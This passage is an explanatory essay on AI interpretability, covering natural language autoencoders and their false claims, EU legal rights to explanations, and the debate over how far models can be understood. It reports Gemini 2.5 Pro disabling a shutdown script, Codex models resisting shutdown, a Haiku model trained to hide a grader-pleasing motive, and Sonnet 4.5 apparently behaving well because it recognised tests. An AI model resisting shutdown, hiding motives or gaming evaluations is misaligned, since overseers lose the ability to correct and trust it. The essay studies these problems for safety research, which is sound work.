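The researchers report progress as *variance explained*, 1 − L/L<sub>0</sub>, where L<sub>0</sub> is the error from always guessing the average activation. It is 0 if the descriptions don't help and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect.

The reconstructor can learn in the ordinary way, because its guess is a list of numbers that the training program compares with h. The verbalizer's output is text, which a program can't adjust by small amounts, so the researchers use *reinforcement learning* (training by reward). In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to the best reconstructions.

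The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or even to be about h. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. They made two changes to prevent this.

The first was a better starting point. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random places and asked it to list what a language model would most need to consider to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

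They also penalized the verbalizer for changes in how it writes. At each token, the penalty compares its next-token probabilities with those it had after learning from the summaries, and grows as the two diverge. With both changes, training raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an outside test of the published versions on held-out data, which gave 0.712.

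The descriptions also became more informative by some measures. During training, NLAs for three Claude models improved on five tests in which the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some of the gains were small. On a test that asked for a classification of the text, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The verbalizer had thus learned most of what it needed for this test from Claude's summaries, before the reconstruction training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

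To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

They also used the reconstructor to test a description by changing the model's activation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added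 difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

### Other ways to read activations

An NLA describes whatever is most useful for the verbalizer to mention, while an *activation oracle* answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" The oracle learns from examples with known answers, which limits what it can learn about. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers, which may be harder to notice because the question suggests what a sensible answer would be.

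The *Jacobian lens* is a simpler tool that reads out concepts with a single linear formula for each layer. The formula comes from measuring how small changes in the activations affect what the model computes later, averaged over many tokens. Some tokens give very noisy measurements, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that sorting activations into groups and discarding the unhelpful groups made the lens better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A linear formula has less capacity than a full language model to introduce made-up details, but it outputs only a set of concepts, without sentences connecting them.

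### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions for Opus 4.6 with the text the model had been reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The text supported 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details. The proportion of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

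Published NLAs for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the source text. In the four NLAs they tested, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, but the description gave three different real names, all wrong.

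Most claims that the text doesn't support are probably confabulations. Such a claim could be true of the activation if, for example, the model had misread the name, but a model that misread its input this often would be useless.

The same descriptions were still informative. Another language model that saw only the description picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, descriptions became more useful for tasks like this, but the share of unsupported claims also rose.

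Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the truth of an NLA's descriptions matters to the reconstruction. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in the normal way, and another that started from false summaries written by Claude. After training, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%, even though 99.3% of the claims in the second NLA's descriptions were false. Only 7.6% of the claims in the normal NLA's descriptions were true, down from 21% at the start of the reconstruction training.

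This is possible partly because a few true words can explain much of the variance. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, still explained 67% of the variance.

In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every starting summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed it completely in under 100 rounds. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it used up space in a length-limited description without helping the reconstructor. Reconstruction training therefore removes useless text, but a false statement stays if it helps to identify the activation.

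### Identifying an activation or describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem is built into the method. Suppose a description contains two statements, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. Readers care about the second because it describes what the activation does, but the reconstruction might be just as good without it, or with a false statement in its place, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

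*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor in the published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scores true descriptions of an activation above false ones. The study assumed that the NLA's own description was true, and scored each description by how close its reconstruction came to the real activation. The NLA's description scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with a single claim changed to a false one, it scored better in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the margin of error includes 50%.

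In one conversation, the false copy of the description only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". This moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to an existing error of 22 degrees. By Pythagoras, a good approximation for small angles, the new error is √(22<sup>2</sup> + 1.6<sup>2</sup>), or 22.06 degrees, an increase of 0.06. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, much more than the false word did.

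Unlike a human reader, the judge could compare each reconstruction with the real activation, so a human might do even worse. But the assumption that the original descriptions were true is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found that the source text didn't support 92.6% of the claims from the published Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. Denamganaï also tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning or why.

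Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to an answer when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so reconstruction favours true claims to some extent, though they describe the effect as noisy. The claims were again about the input text.

### Checks by independent methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They read descriptions for recurring themes, give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens, and then look for confirmation elsewhere.

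For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, then searched for such data and found it. The descriptions had led them to a fact they could confirm without the NLA.

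In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and that this feature outweighed one for the tool's result.

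Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. An AI agent had to find out why a modified version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believed its graders were biased towards, and to hide this. Neither the agent nor the NLA had access to the training data that caused the behaviour. The agent found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed separate features for some of the odd habits, but not the motive behind them.

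This is a real improvement over a very low starting point, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Simpler methods also did well when available. An agent that could search the documents from the model's initial training for terms like "reward model" often found the cause almost immediately, and adding the NLA didn't help it further.

The hardest claims to check are about what a model has noticed but not written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety or ability test as a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each answer, and counted the answer if any description mentioned being in a test. They counted 26% of answers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the share stayed the same or fell. It rose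 when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but reply that it could be a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or of the format of exam questions, which would respond in the same way to all three changes. The experiments therefore don't show that the model believes someone is testing it. The descriptions can also be incomplete. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, it sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, yet descriptions of tokens next to that statement didn't mention that possibility.

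They argue more broadly that independent checks are available mainly where people need them least. Researchers can search the training data to explain an unexpected reply in Russian, but they may have nothing to compare the description with when a model hides a goal. This seems right about confirming a description, but even an uncertain hint can be useful if it leads to a search that can succeed, as it did with the Russian data.

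### Proposed repairs

Šekrst and Geld propose to make the rabbit test routine. For each statement about what an activation does, a program would edit the statement and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the statement, and the program marks it as unverified. If it does change, the program can apply the difference to the model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the statement is true. They also want developers to print these statements separately from those that only identify the activation, and to publish the rate of false claims wherever someone can check them. Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure yet, and the rabbit test worked only about half the time in a case where the edit was easy to choose.

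Denamganaï recommends judging NLAs by whether they can distinguish a true description from a similar but false one, and adding such comparisons to their training. These comparisons are easy to make for claims about the input text, but for claims about a model's plans, someone would first need to know which descriptions are true. Dingeto, whose method trains the model itself (see the previous section), also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer.

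Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. Right and left average to zero, so a reconstructor that must make a single guess does no better with the description than without it, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In their version, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" indicates that the original points right. Training rewards descriptions that help remove the noise over a wide range of noise levels.

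The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Model | Published NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun of the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Compared with the reruns, which are the fairest baseline, the new reward cut the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, while the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. Most claims are still unsupported, though. The reward still depends on how well a description predicts the activation, so a false statement that improves the prediction can still raise the reward.

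### Any model, any activation or any decision

The method behind NLAs seems to apply to any language model whose weights are available. It has worked on several Claude models and on open models from four other developers. Each NLA is much less general, because it is trained for one layer of one model. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end chips. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA can also describe lightly retrained versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest of the four models they tried.

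An NLA will also produce text for any activation at its layer, including ones that no input produced. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations, as in "king minus man plus woman", and asked the verbalizer to describe the result. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions included the expected word ("queen" in this example), and they hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to structure in the activations. But because an NLA always produces a description, the reader gets no warning when that description is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information in activations into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

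An NLA's descriptions also depend on the layer it is trained on. In the investigation of the modified Haiku 3.5, an NLA trained just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that referred to the hidden motive. One trained two-thirds of the way through described individual biases but not the motive.

None of these tools can yet explain every decision a model makes. An NLA describes what the activations contain at one point, but not how the model got there or what it does next. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would produce up to 5 million tokens of text, which would take roughly 260 hours to read at 238 words a minute. An attribution graph traces the steps to an output, but only for one token at a time, and for most prompts it doesn't give a satisfying account. For the rigged calculation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed both tools,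 using the descriptions to suggest an explanation and the graph to test it.

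## Partial explanations and what they are good for

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness for complex networks, and no current tool comes close to it for a language model. That leaves partial explanations, and whether one is good enough depends on what its reader wants to do. An applicant challenging a refusal can use a fairly modest explanation. An engineer fixing a fault needs one that still holds when the model changes. Someone who has to rule out hidden behaviour needs far more than either, because they must account for everything the model might do.

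### Contesting a decision

The lending network from the first section rejects the applicant at (3, 3), who earns $30,000 and owes $30,000. An adequate explanation would be: "We refused because of your debts. We would have approved the loan if you owed less than $27,500 or earned more than $40,000." This leaves out how the network weighs debt against income and how it handles other applicants. But if she actually owes $20,000, she can see that she was refused because the lender's records are wrong.

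In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what EU data protection law requires in such cases. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good. The explanation was readable but, according to the Austrian court, contradicted the facts.

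The Court held that a person in CK's position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity is no excuse for failing to explain it. A list of all the weights and operations, which Gilpin and colleagues would call a perfectly complete explanation, would therefore fail the legal test. The law requires a partial explanation that is both readable and faithful.

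The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work this out without examining the network's internals. For a form with 40 yes/no questions, testing every change to at most three answers takes 10,700 runs, which a small model can complete in a fraction of a second.

Such an account can be correct even when the principle it states is false. An applicant at (3, 3) who believed in the invented minimum income of $40,000 would correctly conclude that earning more than that would bring approval. But the applicant would also wrongly conclude that paying off $10,000 of debt would not have worked. A company that invented the rule would not be explaining the principles it actually applied.

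Somebody has to be able to check an explanation, and the Austrian court had appointed an expert to work out how to check Dun & Bradstreet's. The expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice decided that a company claiming that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge with the list could test whether the stated rule reproduces the scores. That would expose many false explanations, but it could miss one that happens to produce the same scores.

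The EU's data protection rule covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right also applies when a person makes the final decision using a system's output. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit assessment, when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is less demanding than explaining how the system reached its output.

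The original Act (2024) applied most of its rules from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main obligations for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, so the right to an explanation has apparently applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

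Existing methods can meet these standards for decisions based on tables of data. A lender can use a readable model, or rerun an opaque one with altered data. Popular attribution scores are a poor choice, since they can't reliably show whether a higher income would have helped.

Decisions made by language models are harder to explain to the people they affect. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The reasons it writes when prompted often leave out something that influenced its decision, so the company could instead run each application 100 times as submitted and 100 times with one fact changed. If the model rejects an applicant 90 times with a two-year gap in employment and 20 times without it, the gap clearly matters. This gives the applicant something to contest but doesn't show why the gap counted. The Court was ruling on a credit score, and it isn't clear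 whether such evidence would satisfy its requirement to explain the principles applied.

### Finding a fault

An engineer needs to know the cause of a fault in enough detail to fix it. The explanation is adequate if changing that cause also removes the fault in new cases. It can ignore nearly everything else about the model. Some false leads are acceptable if they are quick to check.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an investigation of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't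 both follow, and sometimes put the maths first. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

This explanation predicted which change would remove the fault without referring to weights or activations. It holds for one model in one setting. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification.

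Researchers can also test explanations on faults they have planted. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked other researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But it warns that the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Developers outside such an experiment may not have these documents.

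In Anthropic's similar test, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder found the planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, far more often than agents without one. Even a success rate this low is useful for finding faults. If ten agents searched independently, at least one would find the motive 72% to 80% of the time, and people could check the ten suggestions. Agents built on the same model probably miss the same things, though, so the real figure would be lower.

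A partial explanation can also send researchers in the wrong direction. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), co-written by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, collects several examples. In a 2021 study, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. When they used a different set of sentences, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. In 2020, researchers found that some saliency maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers. An engineer who used such a map to find out what a classifier had learned would see much the same picture if those layers had learned nothing.

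These studies tested the explanations without measuring what users did with them. The *ALMANACS* benchmark did measure that, and mostly found no effect.

### Ruling out hidden behaviour

An explanation that covers most of a model may be excellent for finding faults but nearly useless for showing that the model has no hidden dangerous behaviour. One example is enough to establish a fault, but ruling out such behaviour requires accounting for every input the model might receive and every part that might produce it.

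Testing alone has the same limitation. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of catching it. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, random tests will almost certainly miss it, while anyone who knows the phrase can trigger it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. Jack Lindsey's team suspected that the model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a *steering vector*, a direction in the activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

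The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, but this was enough to discredit the reassuring result of zero, if not to establish the true rate. Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of what the team observed. They doubt this happened here, but think it is important to check.

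Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure it contains no mechanism for deception. In a model the size of GPT-3, an unexplained 0.1% of the weights would be 175 million, more than 700 times as many as in the whole network that learned to add modulo 113.

A reader of the post suggested getting round this by running only the 99.9% that people understand, which in effect replaces the model with its explanation. Another reader agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they address. A further objection was that even the 99.9% might be a very long list of rules of thumb. Each rule might make sense alone, but nobody would know what they do together.

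The results of Anthropic's test with planted motives look very different for this purpose. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and one agent searches and finds nothing. An agent misses a real motive at least 85% of the time, so the chance falls only to about 9%. Anthropic's researchers had trained the model to hide its motive, but not against this particular tool. A model trained against the tool might be even harder to catch.

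Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards (something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He previously believed that interpretability was a realistic path to that reliability, and perhaps the only one. He now recommends combining the two methods, because evidence from inside a model may catch some of what behavioural tests miss.

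Another reader of the post argued that developers only need to know whether deception is increasing or decreasing from one model to the next, since models close to being aligned would help correct their successors. Finding that out would take much less than a complete search. But a measured decrease could also mean that newer models are better at hiding deception, which is the explanation Anthropic's team found for Sonnet's perfect score.

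### Pragmatists and reductionists

These limits led to a public dispute in 2025 over what interpretability research should aim for. In April, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for heavy investment in the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to Hendrycks's article, Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Nanda and Hendrycks replied in May. In a July interview with Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda went further, calling the most ambitious version of the programme probably dead.

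In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team's main goal is to make sure the arrival of AI as capable as people goes well, and it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It thinks research without regular feedback tends to go astray, so it recommends giving each project a *proxy task*, a measurable test that stands in for the real goal, such as finding a planted motive or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

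Part of the team's evidence comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but found that a better score was a poor predictor of what the tool could do. Testing them on tasks was more informative, and the results were often disappointing. For Sonnet 4.5, for example, directions found by autoencoders did no better than the simple steering vector.

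The team also gives reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering remains out of reach. A model's behaviour increasingly depends on long exchanges and outside tools, which complicates the algorithm to be explained. Models also show *self-repair*, in which other components compensate when researchers disable one, so an important component may look unimportant. The team suspects that networks combine some readable structure, which contains the main causes of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. In its view, past successes came from the readable part, and researchers have explained little of the tail. If so, partial explanations will remain useful for contesting decisions and finding faults, but they could miss hidden behaviour in the tail.

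Hendrycks objects to the method as well as the goal. He argues that AI models are complex systems, made of huge numbers of weak connections, and that scientists don't study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and he thinks it unlikely that a paragraph could capture the behaviour they produce. If it could, developers could make the model vastly smaller. He also argues that any compressed account leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

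The argument about size, like Rudin's first premise, doesn't apply to an explanation of a single refusal. The argument about unusual cases is stronger, especially when the goal is to rule out hidden behaviour. But Hendrycks goes too far when he calls the returns from interpretability roughly nonexistent. Google DeepMind shares his doubts about reverse-engineering but lists real uses for interpretability, such as working out what a model learned from additional training.

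He recommends *representation engineering*, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing circuits. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 is a tool of this type, so its success supports his recommendation. But it has the same limits on proving that something is absent.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists haven't given up. This is a fair reply to the claim that complex systems can't be explained at all, but easy access to the networks has not been enough so far. A reader of Nanda's May post who has experience in neuroscience thought that interpretability and neuroscience share the same basic problems, and that being able to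 run more experiments doesn't remove them.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing in a personal capacity. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, and a programmer can easily form a false picture. Watching the whole program run exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is good or that it is only pretending to be.

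He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and someone who knows why it works is more likely to anticipate the failure.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from an explanation and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares a well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2 with his team's sparse models. The circuit, for the task with John and Mary, involved more than 1,500 separate channels for moving information between words and left out the hidden units entirely. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels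 and units. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable rather than explaining an existing one.

A critic replying to Gao's post argued that no person can fully understand an AI system, because these systems absorb much of the world's detail and nobody can hold all of it in their head. Gao could respond that a person only has to answer particular questions, given enough time. The critic's answer to this was that even one fully reliable answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If Gao settles for answers that are merely more robust, the critic saw little reason to call the goal ambitious. The critic seems right about certainty, but the difference between a somewhat robust answer and a very robust one could still matter a lot to someone deciding whether to release a model.

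Supporters of the ambitious goal also argue that if a developer uses a partial signal, such as a deception detector, to decide which models to keep, the process favours deceptive models that the detector misses. They add that a developer who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly. The pragmatists partly concede the general point, warning that optimising too hard for a proxy task defeats its purpose.

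*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises how the pragmatic programme measures success. Work on a model's internals takes more effort than work on its outputs, but pragmatists judge both by results on the same tasks. The research that continues is then whatever beat the easier methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. Google DeepMind holds that ambitious research should also have to show results on tasks, and that understanding can be tested this way, because someone who understands a model should be able to predict what a change will do.

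Nanda, Hendrycks and Gao do not seem to have changed their positions in 2026. They disagree more about where extra effort should go than about what is possible today. Google DeepMind still wants complete reverse-engineering to be one of several approaches, and Gao concedes that it may be impossible. In May 2025 Nanda qualified his pessimism, saying that he couldn't predict what would happen if large numbers of highly capable AI systems did the research. Given how much AI agents already did in ARC's estimation contest, forecasts based on the pace of human researchers may soon be unreliable.
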